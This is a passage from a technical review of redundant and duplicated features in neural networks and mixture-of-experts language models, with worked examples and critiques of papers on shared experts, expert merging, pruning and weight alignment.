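A copy harms performance only if it displaces something useful. Scherlis and colleagues describe the trade-off with a toy model that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. In the best solution, a little more capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for every partly encoded feature. Very important features get a full dimension before the benefit of more capacity falls to that level, while unimportant ones get nothing.

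The following example applies their formulas to four features with importances of 4, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. It assumes a kurtosis of 5, which means the features are usually near zero and occasionally large.

| Dimensions available | Capacity of each feature | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 1, 0.875, 0.875, 0.25 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Removing a duplicate reduces the error from 10 to 3.6 if the duplicate occupies one of three dimensions, but doesn't reduce the error if it occupies one of five. Duplicates can therefore affect the error very differently in two systems that lose the same number of slots or dimensions to them.

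Similarly, sharing features helped the small multi-input network of Sun and colleagues much more than the wider one. We would expect this difference if duplicates mattered mainly when neurons were scarce, though duplicates weren't its only cause.

Sparse autoencoders probably run short of slots. Michaud and colleagues cite a finding that dictionaries learn concepts roughly in order of how often they occur. A duplicate is therefore likely to take the slot of one of the rarest features the dictionary could otherwise have included. Losing that feature might matter a great deal to a researcher looking for a rare but dangerous behavior, even if it hardly affects the average reconstruction error.

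In image recognition, other features may make up for a missing one. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) split ImageNet photographs into bands of spatial frequency, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail, and trained a separate network on each band. Every network exceeded 60 percent accuracy, and one exceeded 65 percent on a band in which people could not recognize the picture.

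A network without room for fine-detail features could therefore still recognize many objects by their broad shapes. But the bands were not completely interchangeable, as Ramesh and colleagues found that some information was available only from combinations of bands. Accuracy also rose as a network received more bands, with diminishing returns. Because they trained a separate network on each band, their results don't show that a trained network could switch to other features by itself.

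### Averaging and backup copies

Copies can improve a prediction if they make different errors. Suppose g detectors each output the true strength of "dog" plus independent noise with variance σ². Their average has noise variance σ²/g, so four detectors halve the typical error. If the errors of any two detectors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/g). With ρ = 0.5, averaging four detectors leaves 62.5 percent of the original variance, and adding more can never remove more than half. Exact copies that receive the same input make identical errors, so averaging them doesn't help.

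Wide image networks seem to benefit from averaging over duplicated features. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) examined the last hidden layer of several types of network. Above a critical width, the neurons tended to divide into groups that carried identical information and differed from each other only by independent noise. The number of groups grew in proportion to the width. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis that describes the same phenomenon, explains that wider networks predict better because they average over more of these groups.

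The clones improved accuracy without encoding anything new, which is strong evidence that redundant features aren't always wasted. But Doimo and colleagues found them only in networks that had reached zero training error and were trained with regularization, which discourages overfitting. A network that already fits every training example has less need for new features, so the clones may have displaced few useful ones. The result doesn't show that copies would be the best use of neurons in a network that still lacks important features.

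A second detector can also take over if the first one fails. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, both fail 1 percent of the time. The backup works only if each detector can do the whole job alone, which the two parts of a divided neuron cannot.

*Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) cites experiments by Nanda and colleagues in which a random selection of a layer's neurons supported nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Information in such a layer is evidently spread over many neurons, which can happen without any single feature being duplicated. Not every part of a model has a backup, however, as removing Monet's Python experts showed.

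Bi and colleagues argue that learning works best at an intermediate level of redundancy. They measure redundancy by how far a set of variables is from being independent. For two normally distributed neurons with correlation r, one version of the measure is −½ ln(1 − r²). This is 0 when the neurons are unrelated, 0.83 at a correlation of 0.9, and infinite for exact copies. Bi and colleagues report that generalization peaked near the predicted intermediate level in experiments with masked autoencoders, which are networks that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of their input. But the measure includes every kind of dependence, even between different features that often occur together, so an engineer can't use the result to decide how many duplicates to keep.

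### Avoiding calls to other experts

Experts can also save computation by keeping their own copies of common features. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* describes an extreme theoretical construction in which each input contains at most *a* features and every possible combination of *a* features has its own expert. The router would send each input to an expert whose combination includes all the features present, and that expert could represent them without interference.

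With 20 features and two present at a time, having one expert for each pair takes 190 experts with two dimensions each. Every feature appears in 19 experts, so the model uses 380 dimensions to encode 20 features. A dense layer could represent them equally well with 20 dimensions and less memory, but it would have to compute all 20 for each input. The mixture computes only two, plus the router's output.

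If two experts can process each input, as in the Scale SAE of Xu and colleagues, the same savings are possible with almost no duplication. Twenty one-dimensional experts could hold one feature each, and the router would activate the two that match the input. But real inputs usually contain far more features than there are active experts, so features still have to share experts. Copying the most common features may then take less compute than activating another expert whenever they occur.

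### Training experts to learn from each other

Experts may even improve when engineers deliberately make them more alike. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MoDE*, argue that experts suffer from "narrow vision", because each one learns mainly from the examples that the router assigns to it. It may therefore miss features that would help with its own examples but are easier to learn from others. Their remedy is mutual distillation, which trains the experts to imitate each other. For two experts with outputs e₁ and e₂, the training error becomes

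L = L_task + α · mean((e₁ − e₂)²),

where α sets the strength of the imitation. This α is unrelated to the one that describes feature frequencies.

The researchers studied the effect in detail on a data set of 2,000 examples in ten classes. Both experts processed every input, but the router gave nearly all the weight to one of them. To test the experts separately, the researchers gave each one full weight on the examples where the router had given it more weight.

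| Strength α | Agreement between experts | Accuracy of expert 1 | Accuracy of expert 2 | Accuracy of whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 92.75% | 96.69% | 94.50% |
| 0.01 | 61.25% | 95.25% | 97.56% | 96.25% |
| 100 | 100% | 96.00% | 95.90% | 94.50% |

Moderate imitation improved both experts while they continued to specialize in different classes. With very strong imitation, the experts always agreed and the whole model was no better than before. The individual accuracies in the last row can't be correct as printed. Each test example belongs to one expert, so if both experts were about 96 percent accurate, the model should also have scored about 96 percent when it used only the preferred expert, but Xie and colleagues report 94.25 percent for that test.

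The improvement from 94.50 to 96.25 percent is only seven more correct classifications out of 400 test examples, but other experiments support it. Over ten runs on the same data, average accuracy rose from 93.80 to 95.25 percent. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 75.45 to 78.24 percent, while a single network without experts reached 75.94. Distillation also helped on all seven tabular data sets when the router activated only two of ten experts for each input.

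These results suggest that overlap between experts can be useful, but Xie and colleagues didn't check which features the experts shared. They compared outputs, and two experts can give the same answer using different features. They explain the benefit by proposing that imitation leads an expert to use features it had neglected. If so, some of the new features would duplicate ones in the other expert, and they helped accuracy more than any features they displaced.

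The experiments also give some indication of whether capacity was scarce. On the data set of 2,000 examples, going from two to eight experts without distillation raised accuracy from 93.80 to only 94.33 percent, less than distillation achieved with two experts. Two distilled experts also beat eight ordinary ones on three of the other six tabular data sets. But on a data set of artificial characters, eight ordinary experts reached 65.40 percent, compared with 64.25 percent for two distilled ones. Extra capacity was more valuable there, so wasting it on duplicates would probably have done more harm.

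## Sharing, merging and removing duplicates

If duplicated features waste capacity, engineers should be able to remove the copies with little loss in performance, or improve the model by using that capacity for something else. They can design the model so that fewer copies arise, merge or delete experts after training, or add a penalty for similarity between experts. The results are indirect evidence of how much duplication there was.

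### Shared experts

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary mixtures of experts store common knowledge several times. Tokens that go to different experts may need the same knowledge, so each of those experts has to learn it. The paper proposes a shared expert as a remedy.

Suppose a layer has 16 experts and activates two for each token. Dai and colleagues split each expert into four smaller ones, giving 64, and activate eight, so the amount of computation stays the same. One of the 64, the shared expert, runs on every token, and the router picks seven of the other 63. For an input u, the layer's output is u + S(u) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(u), where S is the shared expert, the sum runs over the seven chosen experts Eᵢ, and gᵢ is the router's weight for each.

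The shared expert should learn common features faster than the others. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each of the 63 routed experts trains on a ninth of the past-tense verbs, while the shared expert trains on all of them. Once it has learned "past tense", the routed experts have less error left to correct and are less likely to learn the feature themselves. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) supports part of this with a proof that shared experts need less data than routed ones to reach the same statistical accuracy. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) adds the condition that the common part of the task must suit the shared expert's way of learning better than that of the routed experts, though it doesn't have to be simple.

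Dai and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Their design reached a prediction error of 1.808, compared with 1.867 for GShard, an earlier design with 16 large experts. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match it. Some of this advantage came from splitting the experts, but adding only a shared expert to GShard also improved its results on most benchmarks. Using one, two or four shared experts made little difference, with errors of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811. The common features therefore either fit into one small expert or account for little of the error.

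Dai and colleagues tested whether the routed experts still held copies of the shared expert's features by switching off the shared expert and activating one more routed expert instead. The error rose from 1.808 to 2.414, so the model gave the correct token a little over half its previous probability on average. The routed experts evidently couldn't replace the shared one. We would expect this if the model stored common features only once, but later layers had also never run without the shared expert's output, so some of the damage may come from that disruption.

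In another test, they blocked each token's highest-scoring routed experts, so the router had to choose others. Their model's error rose faster than the enlarged GShard's, although both started at the same level. They conclude that their model's routed experts are less redundant than GShard's. But the two models also differ in the size of their experts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the shared expert.

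Later experiments mostly found small benefits from shared experts. *MoE-ViE* (2026) compared image models with 32 experts in total. One shared expert raised all 11 reported scores by 0.1 to 2.0 points, but four of the scores were lower with four shared experts than with none. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) trained small mixtures to imitate one layer of an ordinary language model. Mixtures split evenly between shared and routed neurons left 2.3 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.0 percent for those without shared neurons. In *Chain-of-Experts* (2025), a shared expert helped on a test of physical common sense but made little difference on two other benchmarks.

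The benefit of shared experts may also disappear when more experts are active. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, trained matched models at four sizes, from 100 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Models with two shared experts did better when six experts were active per token, but the advantage shrank or vanished with ten. Without shared experts, going from six to ten active experts lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.87 to 2.23 points, depending on the model's size. With shared experts, the same change lowered perplexity by at most 0.58 points and slightly raised it at two of the four sizes.

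One possible reason is that the models had fewer duplicates to remove. If each token reaches ten experts, a single routed expert can supply a common feature to many tokens, much as activating several experts reduced copying in the Scale SAE. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest instead that the shared experts contribute so much of the layer's output that changing the routed experts has little effect, which makes it hard to train the router to pick the best ones. They replaced the learned router with random choices in one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this reduced performance much less in models with shared experts than in models without them.

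Their remedy, MirrorMoE, makes the router choose some experts that contribute almost nothing. It mixes the usual softmax probabilities with the probabilities obtained by reversing the signs of the scores. In the earlier example, four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 had probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the reversed probabilities make up 30 percent of the mixture, the results are 0.46, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.22, so the router picks experts 1 and 4. It still weights their outputs by the usual probabilities, 0.64 and 0.03, so expert 4 adds very little. With this change, the models with shared experts consistently beat those without. This supports the explanation that the router caused the problem, because MirrorMoE doesn't change what the experts can store.

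### Experts shared between layers

Shared experts can reduce copies within a layer, but different layers may still repeat each other. Hua and colleagues therefore put most of a model's experts, which they call Meta Experts, into a pool that many layers can use. An ordinary model with 16 layers and 128 routed experts in each has 2,048 experts, and each expert serves only one layer. In the best design, the first two and last two layers keep their 128 private experts. The 12 layers in between keep 32 private experts each and contribute the other 96 to the pool, which holds 1,152 in total. Alternate layers use different halves of the pool. Each token in a middle layer goes to four private experts and four from the pool, so the amount of computation doesn't change.

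Hua and colleagues then shrank the pool and found that their models matched the ordinary ones with 70 to 80 percent as many experts. The reduction was greater in larger models. They had tuned the training settings for the ordinary models, which makes the result more convincing. The ordinary models also had a shared expert in every layer, so any copies the pool removed had remained despite the shared experts.

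The lower error could have causes other than fewer duplicates. A middle layer chooses among 128 routed experts in the ordinary model, but among 320 even with the smallest pool, which leaves the 16-layer model with 72 percent of its experts. This wider choice could lower the error even if the ordinary model contained no copies. Hua and colleagues suggest that sharing also helps because several layers train the same experts. An early layer can then use what those experts learned in later layers, which an ordinary model doesn't allow.

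A pool could also remove the need for some copies. Johnston and colleagues found signs that models store a fact twice when they need it in both an early and a late layer. If both layers can call the same expert, one copy is enough. Two-step questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" would be a good test of whether the pool saves capacity this way.

The redundancy score, which measures how similar whole experts are, didn't always move in the same direction as the prediction error. Activating more private experts per token lowered the score but raised the error. Dividing the pool into two halves raised the score but slightly lowered the error. Hua and colleagues can't explain this second result, but experts can evidently become more alike without harming the model.

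The results on practical tasks are mixed. Hua and colleagues trained five larger models, an ordinary one and four variants with Meta Experts, on 200 billion tokens and tested them on six benchmarks. Only two of the variants had a higher average score than the ordinary model, although the paper concludes that models with Meta Experts consistently outperform it. The design described above averaged 35.3 percent to the ordinary model's 35.1, and did worse on two benchmarks. All five models had the same number of experts, so the tests didn't measure whether a model with 20 to 30 percent fewer experts would perform as well.

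### Merging trained experts

Engineers can also merge similar experts into one after training. *Merge, Then Compress* (2023) introduced an early method for this, M-SMoE, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) describe in *REAP the Experts*. M-SMoE keeps the most frequently used experts as the centers of groups and assigns each remaining expert to a center that the router scores similarly. It then reorders the neurons so that they line up across the experts in each group, and averages the experts' weights, counting the more frequently used experts more heavily.

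In *Sub-MoE*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run all experts on the same tokens and group those with similar outputs. They tested the method on Mixtral, an open language model with eight experts per layer, using eight benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. According to the abstract, the model keeps 96 percent of its original performance with six experts per layer and 86 percent with four (the introduction gives 94 and 87 percent).

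These percentages overstate how much ability the model keeps, because guessing also earns points. Five of the benchmarks mostly offer four answers and three offer two, so random guesses would average about 34 percent. Mixtral's average fell from 67 percent to 64 percent with six experts, keeping about 91 percent of its lead over guessing, and to 58 percent with four, keeping about 72 percent. An extended version of M-SMoE fell to 33 percent with four experts, no better than chance.

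Even the better result is weak evidence of duplication. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite measurements in which Mixtral's experts typically had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.3. They also tried merging experts in random groups. With six experts left, this averaged 61 percent, compared with 64 percent when they merged similar experts. If merging worked mainly by combining copies, we would expect a larger difference.

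It is also unclear mathematically why Sub-MoE works. For each group of experts, the method factors the weight matrix of expert i as Wᵢ = UDVᵢᵀ, where U and D are the same for every expert in the group. It then averages only the matrices Vᵢ, which Li, Zhu and colleagues describe as aligning the experts in a shared subspace. But if the averaging weights are αᵢ, the merged matrix is UD(Σ αᵢVᵢ)ᵀ = Σ αᵢUDVᵢᵀ = Σ αᵢWᵢ, which is the ordinary weighted average of the original matrices. The factorization alone therefore does not align the experts, and any advantage over ordinary averaging must come from other steps, such as the grouping or the removal of small entries from each Vᵢ before averaging.

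If shared experts reduce duplication, merging the remaining experts should do more harm. *ResMoE* (2025) reports that merging methods performed poorly on DeepSeekMoE and attributes this to its shared expert making the other experts more distinct. The results in *Sub-MoE* don't show greater harm to a model with shared experts. With half the experts gone, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen3-30B, which has no shared experts, both kept about 65 percent of their lead over guessing. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only a rough check.

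### Pruning and unused experts

Pruning deletes whole experts and leaves the rest unchanged. Lasby and colleagues show why merging can be worse, even though it retains something of every expert. When two experts are active together, the router can weight them differently for each token. After the two are merged, the router can only set the strength of one fixed combination.

Suppose expert i outputs 10 and expert j outputs 0. For half the tokens, the router gives i a weight of 0.9 and j a weight of 0.1, so the combined output is 9. For the other half, the weights are reversed and the output is 1. If a merged expert must give one constant output, the best choice is 5, with a squared error of 16. In general, if the two weights always sum to one and the difference Δ between the experts' outputs is constant, the smallest squared error is Var(r) × Δ², where r is the weight on expert i. In the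 example, this is 0.16 × 100 = 16. If the experts are exact copies, Δ is zero and so is the error.

Lasby and colleagues also propose a method, REAP, for choosing which experts to delete. For each expert, REAP multiplies the size of the output by the router's weight and averages the product over the tokens for which the expert is active. It deletes the experts with the lowest averages. A rarely active expert can survive if it contributes a lot when it is active. The following results are for two language models with half their experts removed and no further training.

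| Method | Qwen3-30B, coding | Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | GLM-4.5-Air, coding | GLM-4.5-Air, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8% | 72.1% | 58.0% | 74.7% |
| Merging with M-SMoE | 39.7% | 45.1% | 28.4% | 44.4% |
| Merging with HC-SMoE | 36.4% | 54.2% | 41.9% | 56.4% |
| Pruning the least-used experts | 45.2% | 48.3% | 30.8% | 52.1% |
| Pruning with REAP | 54.1% | 50.3% | 51.5% | 55.4% |

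REAP was clearly better at coding, while HC-SMoE, which groups experts by their average outputs, was slightly better at multiple-choice questions. Lasby and colleagues suggest that an averaged expert may be good enough to choose between given answers, but that writing an answer requires finer control by the router. Sub-MoE's multiple-choice results may therefore be weak evidence of how well the merged model would write.

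A pruned model can also lose little accuracy because the test doesn't need the deleted experts. If an engineer deletes an expert that only helps with chemistry, accuracy on coding problems stays the same whether or not another expert has learned the same features. The engineer would have to test the model on chemistry to find out whether another expert had learned them.

Kimi-K2 has 384 routed experts per layer, and many of them seem to be unused for coding rather than duplicated. After REAP removed half of them, coding accuracy hardly changed, from 63.1 to 62.4 percent, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 78.0 to 64.3 percent. If the remaining experts had held copies of everything in the deleted ones, both scores should have stayed the same. Lasby and colleagues also pruned and merged experts based on how they responded to general web text instead of code. Coding accuracy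 then fell sharply, in several cases to zero, so the experts that mattered for code evidently had no adequate copies elsewhere.

A rarely used expert is not necessarily redundant. Deleting the least-used half of Kimi-K2's experts cut coding accuracy to 5.6 percent, while REAP deleted just as many with almost no loss of accuracy. The result depended on which experts remained, so the number of experts a model can do without is a poor estimate of how many duplicates it has.

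An expert can also be active without contributing much. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of the eight active experts in single layers of OLMoE, starting with the one with the highest router weight. With seven removed, the average error rose by 0.02 to 0.08 in five of the six layers tested, and by 0.43 in the last layer. Even there, the median increase was below 0.02, because a minority of tokens accounted for most of the total increase.

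The one remaining expert might contain what the other seven contributed. But earlier layers' results also bypass the experts and continue to the next layer, so the model may not have needed any of the eight for most tokens. Removing the last expert too would help distinguish these explanations. The layer would have been mostly unnecessary for those tokens if the error stayed low, while a sharp rise would mean that the last expert had been doing work the others could also do. Reblitz-Richardson measured small outputs from experts in the same model, which suggest that they often have little influence. This fits poorly with the explanation that the last expert was doing the others' work.

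### Aligning separately trained networks

Averaging two networks can destroy features they share if they encode them in different neurons. Suppose each network has two hidden neurons and receives the strengths of dog cues and car cues as (x₁, x₂). In network A, neuron 1 takes the dog cues as input and sends its activation to the "dog" output, while neuron 2 does the same for cars. Network B is the same, except that the two neurons are swapped. For an input of (4, 0), both networks output 4 for "dog" and 0 for "car".

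If an engineer averages all the weights, each neuron adds half of each cue and sends half its activation to each output. For the input (4, 0), both neurons have an activation of 2, so the outputs for "dog" and "car" are both 2. The input (0, 4) gives the same result, so the averaged network can't distinguish dogs from cars. If the engineer first swaps the neurons in network B, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, averaging preserves both detectors exactly.

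*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three algorithms that search for such a reordering in full-sized networks. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned independently trained ResNets, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. Any weighted average of two aligned networks' weights then had no higher error than the networks themselves, so reordering the neurons was enough to make averaging work for these networks. The paper also gives a counterexample in which reordering isn't enough.

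Merging many networks is harder than merging two. The version of Git Re-Basin for several networks aligns each one to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a poor network, because the networks in it aren't yet aligned with each other. It instead merges networks in pairs and then merges the results in pairs, so eight networks take three rounds. Upcycled experts mostly avoid this problem because their neurons start in the same order.

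Lasby and colleagues found that, within a merged group of experts from a large language model, the experts remained far apart even after M-SMoE had aligned their neurons. They were much farther apart than a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. These experts are therefore not copies of each other with their neurons in a different order, although they could still share individual features.

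Alignment also can't correct every difference between two versions of one feature. In the earlier toy model, the day and night detectors have the directions f + 0.45v and f − 0.45v. Their average is f, which detects dogs equally well by day and by night, so merging them is an improvement. But suppose the day detector gives a weight of 1 to fur color and to sharp outlines, and fires when the total exceeds 1.5. The night detector does the same with a silhouette and eye reflections. Their average gives each of the four cues a weight of 0.5, so a dog by day or by night reaches a total of only 1. The merged detector misses both, even though the engineer matched the two detectors correctly.

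This bears on Park's second claim, that a model has more trouble combining a feature with others when experts encode it differently. Later layers take the experts' outputs as input rather than averaging their weights, so the same later weights have to work for every expert's version of the feature. Suppose the day expert writes a dog of strength 5 as (5, 0) and the night expert writes it as (3, 4), like the two networks in the first example. A later neuron that detects a dog on a leash, with weights of 1 and 0 for the dog part, would receive 5 from the day expert but only 3 from the night expert.

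With weights of 1 and 0.5, the neuron would receive 5 from each expert. But if a third expert writes "car" along (0, 1), a car at strength 4 would add 2 to the neuron's dog signal. If the layer had a spare dimension for "car", the neuron could ignore cars. Later layers can therefore still combine a feature with others when it has several versions, but those versions make interference more likely when dimensions are scarce.

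The best experimental support for Park's second claim comes from Sun and colleagues' two-image network, which shared features successfully only when its two first layers started from the same weights. Park's own merging experiment tests the claim less directly.

### Pushing experts apart

Engineers could also discourage duplicates during training by adding a penalty for experts with similar outputs. A simple version is L = L_task + λ Σ cos²(eᵢ, eⱼ), where eᵢ and eⱼ are the outputs of two experts for the same input, the sum runs over all pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is lowest when all outputs are at right angles. It would push apart the outputs of two experts that both compute "dog", even if both need that feature.

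The toy model shows how this could make things worse. Suppose we penalize the cosine between the two detectors' directions and require each detector to output 1 for its own kind of dog. With a moderate difference between the forms (a = 0.5), the directions ⅔(f + v) and ⅔(f − v) meet this requirement and are at right angles. The cosine falls from 0.66 to 0, so the experts look completely different, but both still detect dogs and each still uses a slot. Each detector now responds to the other kind of dog at only a third of its usual strength, down from 63 percent, so neither can replace the other as well as before.

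The penalty could remove a duplicate only if the expert that loses its dog detector can get the information elsewhere, such as from a shared expert or another expert active at the same time. Otherwise, a penalty strong enough to remove the detector would make that expert miss dogs.

Reducing duplication does not always improve a model. In one setting, feature scaling more than halved the number of near-copies in the Scale SAE, and cluster-aware upcycling made experts less similar and models generally more accurate. But Xie and colleagues improved their networks by making the experts imitate each other. Hua and colleagues also found changes that reduced redundancy but increased the error, so directly penalizing a model's redundancy score could make the model worse.

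Engineers can instead change how they compute the load-balancing loss. Computing it over only a few texts at a time spreads similar tokens over many experts. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) computed it over the whole batch across all processors, so some experts could receive most of the math text as long as others received more of other kinds of text.

This change to the loss improved models of three sizes, with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters, and made their experts specialize more by subject. In math texts, the router sent more than 20 percent of tokens to each of many experts, whereas models with the usual loss showed hardly any specialization. Unlike a similarity penalty, the change lets experts share a feature when they need it. But the study measured specialization by where the router sent tokens, so the better results don't establish that the experts held fewer duplicate features.
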